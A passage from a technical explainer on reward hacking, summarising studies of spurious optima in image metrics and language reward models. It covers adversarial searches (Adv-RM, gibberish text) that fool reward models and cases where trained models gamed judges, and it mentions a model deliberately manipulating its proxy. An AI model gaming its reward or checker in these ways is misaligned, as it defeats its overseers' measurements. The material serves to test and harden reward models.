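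A rule passes an answer only if it finds the reference in it, which explains why it held up. But it also rejects correct answers in an unexpected form. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) cites evidence that such rejections slow learning, and other evidence that models learn to exploit the wrong answers that judges without a reference accept. A developer who can tolerate slower training should generally prefer the rule, because rejecting a correct answer wastes a training example, while accepting a wrong one can teach the model to repeat it.

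### Optimising an image when there is no original

With a no-reference metric $q$, the tester can still run the gradient search from a bad image, this time to maximise $q(x)$. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *When No-Reference Image Quality Models Meet MAP Estimation in Diffusion Latents*, did this with LIQE, a strong metric with a top score of 5. The score rose, but the image developed obvious distortions of texture and colour and looked worse than before.

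They then tried to keep the result close to the starting image $x_0$ by minimising

$$D(x, x_0) - \lambda\, q(x)$$

where $D$ is a distance between images and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the metric. With a small $\lambda$, the score went up and the picture looked no better. As $\lambda$ grew, the artefacts returned. No setting of $\lambda$ improved on the starting image, so the metric's gradient seems to point almost entirely towards changes that viewers either can't see or don't like.

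In *Stochastic BIQA*, Shumitskaya, Pautov and colleagues (2024) altered 100 photographs to raise the scores of five no-reference metrics, limiting the total change to each image to a length of 0.36. For an image of 512 by 384 pixels with values from 0 to 1, that is a typical change of about a tenth of one brightness level out of 255. The scores still rose by an average of 5% of each metric's range. Scores from smoothed versions of the metrics, which take the median score over many noisy copies of the image, rose by only 0.14%.

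The remedy that worked for Zhang and colleagues was to adjust the input noise of a diffusion model instead of the pixels. A diffusion model turns random noise into a natural-looking image, and theirs was reversible, so every image, including the bad ones, corresponds to a particular noise pattern. LIQE's spurious optima should therefore still be in the search space. But a small change to the noise tends to produce another natural-looking image, so the search is less likely to reach them.

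This let them compare eight metrics by how each one changed photographs with real faults, for which no clean original exists. When people judged the results, LIQE and another metric, MUSIQ, were among the best. People preferred the images produced with a version of LIQE based partly on MUSIQ to those produced with the original LIQE.

### Reward models for image generators

A text-to-image model generates a picture from a written prompt, and reward models score the picture, usually together with the prompt. Some measure whether the picture matches the prompt, and others predict which picture people would like. Developers use these scores to train the generator, adjust its starting noise or choose among its outputs. *PAST* (2026) describes reward hacking in this kind of training as an unresolved problem whose effects include distorted structures, lost detail and uniform patterns.

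In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) optimised a generator for CLIP, which measures how well an image matches its text. After 400 steps, the CLIP score had risen by 7.3%, while two scores for human preference had fallen by 2.8% and 4.4%. CLIP picks the image that people prefer only 60.3% of the time, compared with 88.5% for the best reward model they tested. They argue that weak reward models are easier to exploit.

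They also found that different prompts have different reward ceilings. They attribute reward hacking to training towards one global target that some prompts can't reach. But the loss they criticise is a constant minus the reward, and the constant doesn't affect the gradient, so the target itself can't cause the hacking. Raising every prompt's reward without a stopping point could cause it. Because the ceilings vary, a score that is suspiciously high for one prompt may be ordinary for another.

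Ba and colleagues propose to detect hacking by counting the images that score worse than the original model's on every reward. An image that has exploited one reward scores better on that reward, so this count would exclude it. Their other measure, the share of images that improve on every reward, is more useful here.

### What each reward did to the pictures

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the image generator Janus-Pro on one reward at a time for about 3,000 steps. They used three rewards: HPS, which predicts human preference; GDino, which uses an object detector to check that the requested objects are present; and ORM, a vision-language model trained to judge whether the image fits the prompt. They also trained on HPS and GDino together, and tracked each run with eight scores.

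Each reward mostly improved the scores that resembled it. Training on HPS gave vivid, oversaturated pictures that matched the prompt less well, and its scores began to collapse after about 1,200 steps. Training on GDino or ORM gave plain scenes that had the object in the middle and scored lower for beauty. All four runs produced structural errors, such as warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head.

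To find out whether the rewards could see these errors, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of pictures. Each pair had the same prompt, and only one of the two pictures contained artefacts. The table counts how often each score preferred the clean one. (MANIQA and DeQA are no-reference quality metrics.)

| Score | Clean picture higher | Tie | Flawed picture higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 |
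| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 |
| MANIQA | 80 | 0 | 122 |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 |
| GDino | 46 | 143 | 13 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 |

GDino and ORM rarely scored the flawed picture higher, but they usually gave both pictures the same score. Training on them therefore fails to discourage a third arm, much as training on GMSD fails to discourage uniform damage. HPS performed close to chance. Aesthetic Score and MANIQA scored the flawed picture higher more than half the time, so training a generator on either might push it towards artefacts.

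They added their own reward, ArtifactReward, which is the probability that an existing vision-language model answers "no" when asked whether a picture contains unrealistic artefacts. They used about 200 example images to refine the wording of the question. ArtifactReward still got 39 of the 202 pairs wrong, so a harder search could still find many images that it scores wrongly.

They then had GPT-4o grade pictures from the trained models. These are the grades for realism from two sizes of Janus-Pro, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters:

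| Training reward | 1 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| HPS | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| GDino | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| ORM | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| HPS and GDino | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.58 | 0.66 |

The smaller model's images became more realistic under every reward, despite the bears' heads. The larger model's images became less realistic than at the start only when HPS or GDino was used alone. By the base-policy standard described earlier, most of these runs aren't reward hacking, although they produced many images that no one would accept. The pattern is consistent with a weak model having more to gain from an imperfect reward. However, GPT-4o also graded the images without a reference, so its grades may share some of the rewards' faults.

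### Demographic shifts under optimisation

In *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026), Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues tested whether optimising for a reward model's score changes details that the prompt leaves open. They kept the image generator fixed and adjusted only its starting noise to raise the reward. For a neutral prompt such as "a photo of a doctor", they first found noise that produced, say, a Black woman. They then optimised the noise and used a classifier to check whether the person's apparent race or gender had changed.

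For comparison, they ran the same search with a score that uses no training data and rewards only fine detail. The table shows how often a person who didn't look White at the start looked White at the end, averaged over Asian, Black and Latino starting images. The figures for PickScore, Aesthetic Score and the fine-detail score are calculated in the same way from their results.

| Score optimised | Changed to White |
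|---|---|
| HPS | 89.2% |
| ImageReward | 76.1% |
| CLIP | 36.2% |
| PickScore | 21.0% |
| Aesthetic Score | 19.9% |
| Fine detail only | 19.6% |

About a fifth of the images changed even without a learned reward, so PickScore and Aesthetic Score show little effect of their own on race, while HPS and ImageReward show a clear one. The classifier's reliance on CLIP makes the CLIP result harder to interpret, but can't easily explain a gap as large as the one for HPS.

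PickScore had a different fault. When the prompt named the person's race and gender, optimising PickScore raised the share of sexualised images by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. Some of the women were clothed at the start of the search and unclothed by the end, even with ordinary prompts such as a person holding a cellphone.

Abdel Magid and colleagues also scored sets of existing pictures that differed mainly in the person's race or gender. HPS and ImageReward tended to rank pictures of White people highest, even for prompts such as "dishonest", which helps explain where the searches using these models ended. This reverses the check for unwanted invariances, since here the score changes when it should stay the same.

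A picture of a White doctor is an acceptable response to "a photo of a doctor", so no single output in this experiment has to be a spurious optimum. The fault appears only across many outputs, so a tester who inspects them one at a time would pass them all.

### Two uses of a reference

A reference can be an input to the score, something the tester compares the result with, or both. Using it as an input guarantees little. BLEURT received the human translation every time, and training still found a sentence that scored well without matching it. The score has to be built so that a bad match must lower it, as in a pixel distance or a rule that checks for the right answer.

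The second use made BLEURT's failure so easy to see. Yan and colleagues could compare the hotel sentence with the correct translation, and BLEU, which requires matching words for a high score, had fallen to zero. When Zhang and colleagues pushed up the LIQE score, they had no original image to recover. They could see that the picture had got worse, but a less obvious fault would have been a matter of opinion, and they had no reference score for checking whether the search had gone too far or stopped too soon.

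The starting image can partly make up for the missing reference. Abdel Magid and colleagues could see from it that a person's race had changed when nothing in the prompt called for it. But the starting image can't show what a better picture would have looked like, so a tester can still search for high scores without a reference but needs another way to judge the results.

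## Searching a language reward model for spurious optima

A language reward model has no original to recover, but each part of the recovery test has a rough equivalent. (A token, in the table below, is the unit in which a language model reads and writes text, usually a word or part of one.)

| Part | Image metric | Language reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Noise, or a compressed copy of the reference | Random text, a weak answer, or a language model that writes ordinary answers |
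| Search method | Gradient steps on the pixels | Scoring every answer in a small set, swapping tokens, or training a language model to raise the score |
| Target | The reference image | Any answer in the acceptable set |
| Stopping rule | The score levels off, and the tester knows the best possible value | The score levels off or the computing budget runs out, and nobody knows the best possible value |
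| Comparison | Does the final image match the reference? | Is the final answer plainly worse than a reference answer with a lower score? |

The last row changes what the test can establish. A search that returns the reference image has ended at a known point, but there are many good answers, and finding one doesn't rule out a worse answer that scores higher. The tester therefore looks for a counterexample, an answer that is plainly worse than the reference answer but scores above it. One such answer proves that the reward model has a fault, however the tester found it.

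A search that finds no spurious optimum proves much less than one that finds one, because any search covers a tiny part of the space of possible answers. Llama 3, a family of open language models, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. At a thousand answers a second, scoring every one-token answer would take about two minutes, every two-token answer about six months, and every three-token answer about 66,000 years.

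A search can also miss faults that are within its reach. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies of errors in automatic checkers and judges. In one, researchers planted eight biases in a judge and trained language models against it. The models exploited six of the biases, after 68 to 478 training steps, but never the other two. Planting a fault is a good control for any search, much as mean squared error is for the image test. If a search misses a planted fault, its failure to find other faults is weak evidence that there are none.

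### Scoring every one-token answer

The only sure way to find a reward model's maximum is to score every possible answer, which is feasible when the answers are short enough. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* for ten open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Nine of the ten came from the top twenty of RewardBench, a public leaderboard. They gave each model the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in its vocabulary as an answer, including word fragments, emoji and bits of code.

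Two of the models came from the same developer, one built on Gemma 2 and the other on Llama 3.2. The Gemma model gave its highest score, 4.56, to "LOVE", with "felicity", "wonder" and "hope" close behind. It also gave a high score to "sonder", a word coined in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as complex as one's own. The Llama model gave its highest score, 3.36, to "freedom", and also gave high scores to "life", "imagination" and "opportunity". These answers are reasonable, if sometimes odd, so neither model has a spurious optimum among one-token answers to this prompt. This result is firm because the search covered every such answer. However, it applies to only one prompt, and one-token answers are too short to contain much of what people want from a language model.

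The bottom of the ranking was more worrying. The Gemma-based model's lowest scores went to slurs and words for violence, and the Llama-based model's mostly to fragments of code. Both models also ranked words for minority groups near the bottom, and the Llama-based model gave "homosexuals" the second-lowest score in its vocabulary. Christian and colleagues suspect that such words appear too often in the rejected answers of the training data. A search for high scores would miss these words, so both ends of the ranking are worth reading.

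The reward models also scored more than 7,000 items from Wikipedia that visitors to a website had ranked by choosing between pairs, so that the models could be compared with people. The visitors ranked the universe first. Five of the models gave their highest score to "Unconditional love", one to "Compassion", one to the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, and one to "Sports bra". A sports bra is hard to defend as the greatest thing, person or concept ever, so the last model has a spurious optimum, which an exhaustive search of a closed list was enough to find.

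Christian and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. On the Wikipedia items, τ averaged 0.55 between reward models and 0.29 between reward models and people. Ignoring ties, two reward models therefore ordered about 78% of pairs the same way, while a reward model and the website's visitors did so for about 65%. The visitors weren't a representative sample and also saw pictures, so some of their disagreement with the reward models is expected. The disagreement between reward models is harder to excuse, since developers often treat highly ranked reward models as interchangeable.

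Much of the difference between reward models comes from the language models they were built on. In a follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tried 54 versions of the prompt and found that Llama-based reward models favoured words for individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", while Gemma-based ones favoured words for relationships, such as "love" and "family". The same split appeared in the original language models' word probabilities before any preference training, and it persisted when the preference data and training procedure were identical. A developer who reuses preference data with a new base model therefore has to repeat the search, because the optimum may have changed.

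For longer answers, Christian and colleagues used a gradient-guided search, which starts from a string of fixed length, uses the reward model's gradients to propose replacement tokens, and keeps the swaps that raise the score. On the small Gemma-based model, the best three-token answer it found was the word "LIFE" with some punctuation and formatting marks. This scored 9.45, about twice as much as the best single token. When they removed the request for one word and allowed about twenty tokens, the best result was an ungrammatical jumble of warm phrases about authentic love, which scored 9.68. This looks like a fault in the reward model, but they list no score for a well-written answer to the same question, so a reader can't tell whether the jumble outscores one. Scoring a few reference answers first would have shown whether it does.

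### Adv-RM: searching for disagreement

Swapping tokens rarely produces sentences. To find faults in text that people can read, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a language model to do the searching. Nobody can read every answer such a search tries, so their method, Adv-RM, uses a second reward model as a stand-in for the human judge. The search looks for answers that the target reward model scores well and the second scores badly. With $r_1$ for the target's score and $r_2$ for the other model's, both rescaled to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the searching model receives

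$$R_{\mathrm{adv}}(x,y) = \begin{cases} r_1(x,y) - \lambda\, r_2(x,y) & \text{if } r_1(x,y) > T(x) \\ r_1(x,y) - C & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $T(x)$ is the average $r_1$ of ordinary answers to the prompt, and $C$ is a constant chosen to make the second line always worse than the first. The weight $\lambda$ (not the KL weight used earlier) was between 8 and 12.

Suppose $\lambda$ is 10 and $T(x)$ is 0. An answer that scores 2 on both models gets a total of $2 - 20 = -18$. An answer that scores only 0.5 on the target model but −2 on the second model gets $0.5 + 20 = 20.5$. The search therefore mostly favours answers that score very low on the second model, provided they still score above average on the target.

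When Bukharin and colleagues removed the threshold $T(x)$ from the formula, no attack succeeded, presumably because the search moved to answers that both models scored badly. Giving the two models equal weight cut the success rate from 93% to 16%.

The first Adv-RM experiment used a gold reward model. Under the strict criterion, an attack succeeded if the answer scored above average on the target reward model and more than 1.96 standard deviations below average on the gold model. The target and the second reward model differed only in the random seed that set the order of their training data, yet they disagreed enough for the search to work.

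| Search | Strict success on test prompts |
|---|---|
| Replacing words with synonyms | 0% |
| Rewriting the answer in another style | 0% |
| Ordinary training, continued for three times the best number of steps | 1.3% |
| Adv-RM | 100% |

This clearly shows that a failed search doesn't mean a reward model has no spurious optima. A tester who had only synonym replacement and restyling would have found no strict failures.

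The next experiments used three large reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench. Four people compared about 50 pairs of answers for each method, without knowing which method had produced them. Two language models judged a larger set. The table gives the share of pairs in which the judge considered the higher-reward answer worse.

| Target | People | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B | Example of a fault |
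|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 99% | 99% | High scores for repeating the prompt |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 71% | 24% | High scores for nonsense in the middle of a long text |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 76% | 82% | High scores for text without punctuation |

Ordinary overtraining succeeded in only 18% to 24% of pairs by human judgment. The gap between the two Nemotron models is too small to be meaningful with so few pairs, but Llama 405B's 24% suggests that a language model used as a judge can miss the faults that the search finds.

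These successes are not all equally serious. An answer that only repeats the prompt doesn't answer it, but one without punctuation may still be correct and useful, even if it is worse than its rival. The threshold is also low. $T(x)$ was the average score of answers from a model with 8 billion parameters, so an answer can pass it and still score well below a good reference answer. Such an answer is overrated, but it is not a spurious optimum. A tester who wants spurious optima can set $T(x)$ to the reference answer's score instead, though the search will then be harder and will probably succeed less often.

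Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that Adv-RM can miss a bad answer if both reward models overrate it, because the formula penalises the search for finding such an answer. Since reward models inherit so much from their base models, a second reward model with a different base seems safer.

The answers Adv-RM finds can also serve as training data. Bukharin and colleagues paired about a thousand of them with ordinary answers, marked the ordinary ones as preferred, added the pairs to the original comparisons, and retrained the reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Language models trained on the new reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as those trained on a conventional one. Accuracy on RewardBench rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%, so that benchmark would have shown almost no difference between the two reward models. Adding more than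 about a thousand pairs made the results worse, possibly because the answers were too alike. Although Adv-RM stopped finding faults after two rounds, the reward model may still have some.

### Dropping the demand for readable text

Adv-RM searches with a language model that starts as a fluent chatbot and mostly stays close to readable language. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) removed that restriction in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*. They also trained a language model by reinforcement learning, but converted its output into meaningless text before scoring it. The only feedback was the target reward model's score, so the search needed neither a second reward model nor access to the target's internals.

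Their main target was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first on RewardBench 2. They ran two versions of the search and repeated both on a related reward model built on Qwen. They scored eight outputs for each of 100 prompts and compared each output with a GPT-5 answer to the same prompt.

| Text | Llama-based: mean score | Llama-based: above GPT-5's answer | Qwen-based: mean score | Qwen-based: above GPT-5's answer |
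|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 answers | 17.5 | – | 8.1 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.4 | 0% | −7.9 | 1.0% |
| First version of the search | 33.6 | 97.6% | 16.9 | 97.9% |
| Second version of the search | 43.8 | 100% | 14.8 | 92.9% |

The winning texts were repetitive mixtures of code and word fragments from several languages. They are obviously worse than GPT-5's answers because they don't answer the question. If the scores are Bradley–Terry rewards, the gap of 26.3 between the best gibberish and the GPT-5 answers means the model predicts that people would choose the GPT-5 answer about four times in a trillion.

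As the row for random tokens shows, random text scored far below the GPT-5 answers and almost none of it beat them, so both reward models handle typical nonsense correctly. This rules out the explanation that reward models, having learned from ordinary answers, score all unfamiliar text arbitrarily and some of it high by chance. The high scores belong to particular patterns that took a search to find. The training curve supports this, because text from the second version of the search averaged −18.2 before training began. Checking a reward model with random text would therefore have wrongly reassured a tester.

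The winning texts repeat a great deal, while the uniformly random tokens in the baseline hardly ever do, so repetition alone might account for part of the score. Random fragments repeated at the same rate would have been a closer control.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the effect of length by truncating outputs from the first version of the search at intervals of 256 tokens and scoring what remained. The shortest pieces had negative scores. Scores stayed below the GPT-5 average of 17.5 up to 1,792 tokens, but between 1,792 and 2,048 tokens the mean jumped from about 7 to more than 30. A test that scored only the first 1,792 tokens would have missed the spurious optimum, and so would one that scored every one-token answer.

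They take this as evidence that the patterns need a certain length to work, but the cause could also be something in the last 256 tokens. A tester could check this by scoring those tokens alone. Cutting long outputs short doesn't show that short outputs are safe, because a search limited to 200 tokens might well find different patterns that score highly at that length. The result does show that a test should allow outputs at least as long as those the reward model will score in use.

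### Choosing a search

Exhaustive scoring takes so little compute that there is little reason to skip it. It is also the only one of these searches whose negative result the tester can trust completely. It works for more than single tokens. If a reward model will only choose among fifty product categories or a few hundred canned replies, the tester can score all of them and doesn't need a more sophisticated search.

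For open-ended answers, the choice of method depends on which failure the tester is most concerned about. Adv-RM finds faults in text that resembles what a language model might write, but it needs a suitable second reward model and people to judge the results. It also needs much more compute than conventional training. Training one searching model took 192 GPU-hours, and two rounds of attack and retraining brought the total to 672, compared with 224 for conventional training.

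Searching without requiring readable text gives the clearest evidence, because the result is easy to compare with the reference answer. This makes it a good way to check whether a reward model has gross faults. It is less useful as a source of examples for fixing the model, since a developer who trains it to reject gibberish may not correct its overrating of long, confident, wrong answers.

I would be wrong to treat the searches as ranked by strength, though.

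A reward model can pass any one of these searches and fail another, so a tester who can run two should pick two that work differently.

### Whether training would ever reach these optima

Zhang and colleagues' search had no KL limit and forced the output to be meaningless. Ordinary training starts from a fluent model and usually penalises it for moving far from that starting point. One could therefore argue that gibberish optima are real but harmless, because training never reaches them. Christian and colleagues raise a similar doubt about their own results, since it is unclear how a reward model's quirks interact with the language model and the KL penalty during training.

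*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes a search for high-scoring strings in the reward model Starling 7B-alpha. The best string found had a log-probability of about −1,340 under an ordinary chatbot, or a probability of roughly 1 in $10^{582}$. A model that produced this string 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13.35 nats from the chatbot, and its average reward would rise by less than 0.03. By the best-of-n formula given earlier, choosing the best of about 1.7 million ordinary answers would give the same divergence. Training under a KL penalty therefore gives a model little incentive to produce the string. However, the string scored only about 2 points above typical answers, and a 26-point advantage might justify a much larger divergence.

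Spurious optima are a concern because ordinary training has already ended in nonsense several times. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a model in training collapsed into writing only short openings such as "Solution", because the language model judging its answers kept accepting them. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes models that learn to give empty or nonsensical answers when trained on a process reward model, which scores the individual steps of a solution. Training a new process reward model on different labels got rid of the empty answers, but the language model then exploited another fault by putting its whole solution into one long step.

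Direct tests for weaknesses don't reliably predict which scorers a policy will exploit during training. Three of the cases below are mathematics verifiers from *From Accuracy to Robustness*, the study described earlier. The fourth comes from *Reward Under Attack* (2026), as Gupta and Joshi report it.

| Scorer | Direct attack | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier fine-tuned to reason before its verdict | Fooled by up to 35% of attempts with one trick | Exploited with single symbols and gibberish |
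| The same verifier before fine-tuning | Fooled by up to 26% | Not exploited |
| xVerify-3B, which gives only a verdict | Fooled by about 1% at most | Not exploited |
| A process reward model | Resisted gradient-based attacks | Exploited |

*From Accuracy to Robustness* suggests that the untuned verifier was not exploited during training because the models being trained were too weak. If so, a stronger model could exploit it. The process reward model is a bigger problem for anyone who relies on a search, because training exposed a fault that the attack had missed.

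Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm depends mainly on whether the model being trained can find an error and repeat it. In a controlled arithmetic experiment they cite, the damage tracked the product of how much extra reward a trigger brings and how often the starting model produces it. When the checker wrongly rewarded the word "python", accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. When a trigger worked only half the time, the model didn't exploit it.

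This explains much of the apparent conflict. A language model already produces an empty answer or a stock opening now and then, so training has examples to reinforce. It doesn't normally produce two thousand tokens of jumbled multilingual text. But such text can be easier to reach than its starting probability suggests, because training can get there in steps. In Zhang and colleagues' search, the score rose from −18.2 to 43.8 through ordinary updates, each of which reinforced whatever had scored a little better than the rest.

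Most of the collapses also involved checkers and judges of mathematics, and Gupta and Joshi largely leave out reward models trained on human preferences. Adv-RM offers some indirect evidence about those models. Ordinary overtraining seldom produced answers like those Adv-RM found, and often produced good answers with minor quirks such as too much formatting. Yet adding Adv-RM's answers to the training data kept later training stable for longer, which suggests that the faults it exposed were related to ones that ordinary training reaches. Part of the benefit may simply come from more examples of bad answers, since using answers to unrelated prompts as rejected examples also helped.

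A tester can roughly estimate how likely training is to reach each output by computing the output's probability under the starting model. If a short, fairly probable nonsense output scores higher than the reference answer, the reward model needs fixing before anyone trains on it. A long, very improbable one is less urgent if the developer controls the training and keeps the trained model close to the starting model.

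Penalising the developer's model doesn't prevent other people from exploiting the reward model. Bukharin and colleagues note that developers also use reward models to select training data and moderate outputs. If outsiders can submit text to such a system, they can run their own search for text that the reward model scores too highly and submit what they find.

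## Measuring how much optimisation a reward model can bear

A search can show that a reward model has spurious optima, but most reward models probably have some, and developers use these models anyway. Developers therefore need to know how far they can optimise the score before quality starts to fall. To measure this, the tester optimises in stages and scores the outputs from each stage twice, once with the reward model and once with a measure that played no part in the optimisation.

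### Optimising in stages

The tester first sets aside some prompts that the optimisation won't use, then has the system answer them at several stages of optimisation. The stages are checkpoints saved during training for reinforcement learning, and increasing values of $n$ for best-of-n. At each stage, the tester records the average proxy score, the average on the second measure and the KL divergence from the starting model. Both averages usually rise with KL at first. The reward model's limit is the KL at which the average on the second measure peaks.

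Rewards have an arbitrary zero, so the tester shifts both scores so that the starting model averages 0 on each. Dividing each score by its standard deviation over the starting model's answers puts the curves on a common scale.

To estimate the KL of a trained model $\pi$, the tester samples answers from it and averages

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_0(y \mid x)$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model. Each log-probability is a sum over the answer's tokens. If the difference averages 0.01 per token, a 200-token answer contributes 2 nats, so the tester has to know whether a logged KL is per token or per answer.

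The averages should cover many prompts, because a single prompt can mislead. Gao and colleagues give the example of a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. With 10 samples, the proxy picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With 100 samples, it picked an answer about a tornado, which scored −0.34. With 30,000, it picked one about a pothole, which the gold model wrongly scored higher than the sponge, at 0.55. Someone who looked only at this riddle might conclude that quality falls and then recovers.

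### The gold-model experiments

The staged test comes from Gao and colleagues' 2022 experiments, in which a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters served as the second measure. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred, and the proxies learned from 90% of these labels.

For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues didn't have to draw a fresh sample for every $n$. A tester can generate one pool of $N$ answers, rank them from lowest to highest proxy score, and compute how often each would win a random group of $n$. The answer at rank $i$ wins with probability

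$$\binom{i-1}{n-1} \Big/ \binom{N}{n}$$

In a pool of four answers with $n = 2$, the probabilities of being selected are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6, from the answer the reward model scores lowest to the one it scores highest. Weighting the gold scores by these probabilities and adding them gives the expected gold score of best-of-2. The same four answers can also be used for best-of-3.

### The divergence of best-of-n

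The KL formula for best-of-n given earlier is simple because only the ranking of the answers matters. Suppose no two answers have the same score, and let $u$ be the share of the starting model's answers that score below a given answer. For a single random answer, $u$ is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. For the best of $n$, its density is $n u^{n-1}$. The divergence between the two is

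$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\!\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\, du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

For $n = 16$ this is $2.773 - 0.938 = 1.835$ nats, and for $n = 1{,}000$ it is $6.908 - 0.999 = 5.909$ nats. Gao and colleagues plot their curves against the square root of KL, which they call $d$.

| $n$ | KL (nats) | $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 |
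| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 |

Once $n$ is large, doubling it adds only about 0.7 nats. The reward model doesn't appear in the formula, so best-of-16 has a KL of 1.84 nats however good the reward model is. KL measures the amount of selection, and the tester needs the second measure to find out whether that selection improved the outputs.

### The curves for best-of-n and reinforcement learning

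Gao and colleagues found that one formula fitted the gold score under best-of-n and another fitted it under reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets the early gain and $\beta$ sets how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so quality peaked later and higher.

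Setting the derivative to zero gives the peak. For best-of-n, the peak is at $d^* = \alpha/2\beta$, and the gain falls back to zero at $2d^*$, where the KL is four times its value at the peak. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at $d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, and the gain falls back to zero at $e\,d^*$, where the KL is about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

The curves are fairly flat near the top. At half the KL of the peak, the formulas give 91% of the maximum gain for best-of-n and 95% for reinforcement learning. A developer who is unsure where the peak lies can therefore stop well before it and lose little of the gain.

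Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then predicted the gold scores up to $n = 60{,}000$. They are more cautious about the reinforcement-learning formula near the start of optimisation, where its slope is infinite. They also warn that a model capable of deliberately manipulating the proxy could make both formulas fail, so a smooth curve does not rule out a sudden exploit under further optimisation.

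Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same change in gold score. Its KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, because each update starts from the model the last one produced. Some of that KL may come from changes that don't affect either score. In theory the methods are closer. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) cites proofs that best-of-n approaches the ideal solution of KL-limited reinforcement learning, but actual training runs don't follow that solution.

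Developers therefore can't infer a safe KL for one method from a safe KL for another. The methods looked more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, although reinforcement learning at first needed a larger proxy gain to reach the same gold score, and its gold score peaked higher. A best-of-n test takes little compute and is a useful first check on a proxy intended for training, but developers can't use it to decide when to stop training.

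In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty worked like early stopping and did not improve the trade-off. The gold score depended only on the KL the model had reached, and the penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL without raising the gold score. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, however, a higher penalty reduces overoptimisation at a given KL. Gao and colleagues say their result may depend heavily on the training settings, so developers should measure the penalty's effect rather than assume it.

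They also varied the model they were optimising. Models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold scores at almost the same KL, and the larger one gained less because it started from better answers. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the recorded comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that DPO and its relatives degrade similarly at high KL, so they need the staged test too.

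### How much more data helps

Gao and colleagues found that training proxies on more comparisons gave better gold scores, and that proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. They didn't find a clean law for the effect of data, but *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one.

Their gold model has 70 billion parameters and their proxies have 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They sampled 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and paired them, which gave up to 300,000 comparisons. They tested each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each, and recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-$n$ reached at any $n$ up to 8,192.

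The theory behind their law treats each possible answer's true quality as a random draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A given prompt makes a fraction $p$ of all possible answers relevant. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$ nats, the average gain in true quality over the starting model is at most

$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

The two terms inside the minimum come from separate limits, the first of which is the KL budget. Moving a distribution by $K$ nats can raise the average of a normally distributed quantity by at most $K/t + t\sigma^2/2$, for any positive $t$. Choosing $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$ minimises this bound and gives $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

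The second limit is the amount of data. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt. The data contain no information about other answers, so their expected quality is the average. Even perfect use of the comparisons therefore can't do better than picking the best of about $2pM$ random draws. The expected maximum of that many normal draws is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(2pM)}$, and the 1 in the formula accounts for prompts where no compared answer beats the average.

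Take $p = 0.01$, purely as an illustration. With 300,000 comparisons, $2pM$ is 6,000 and the data limit is

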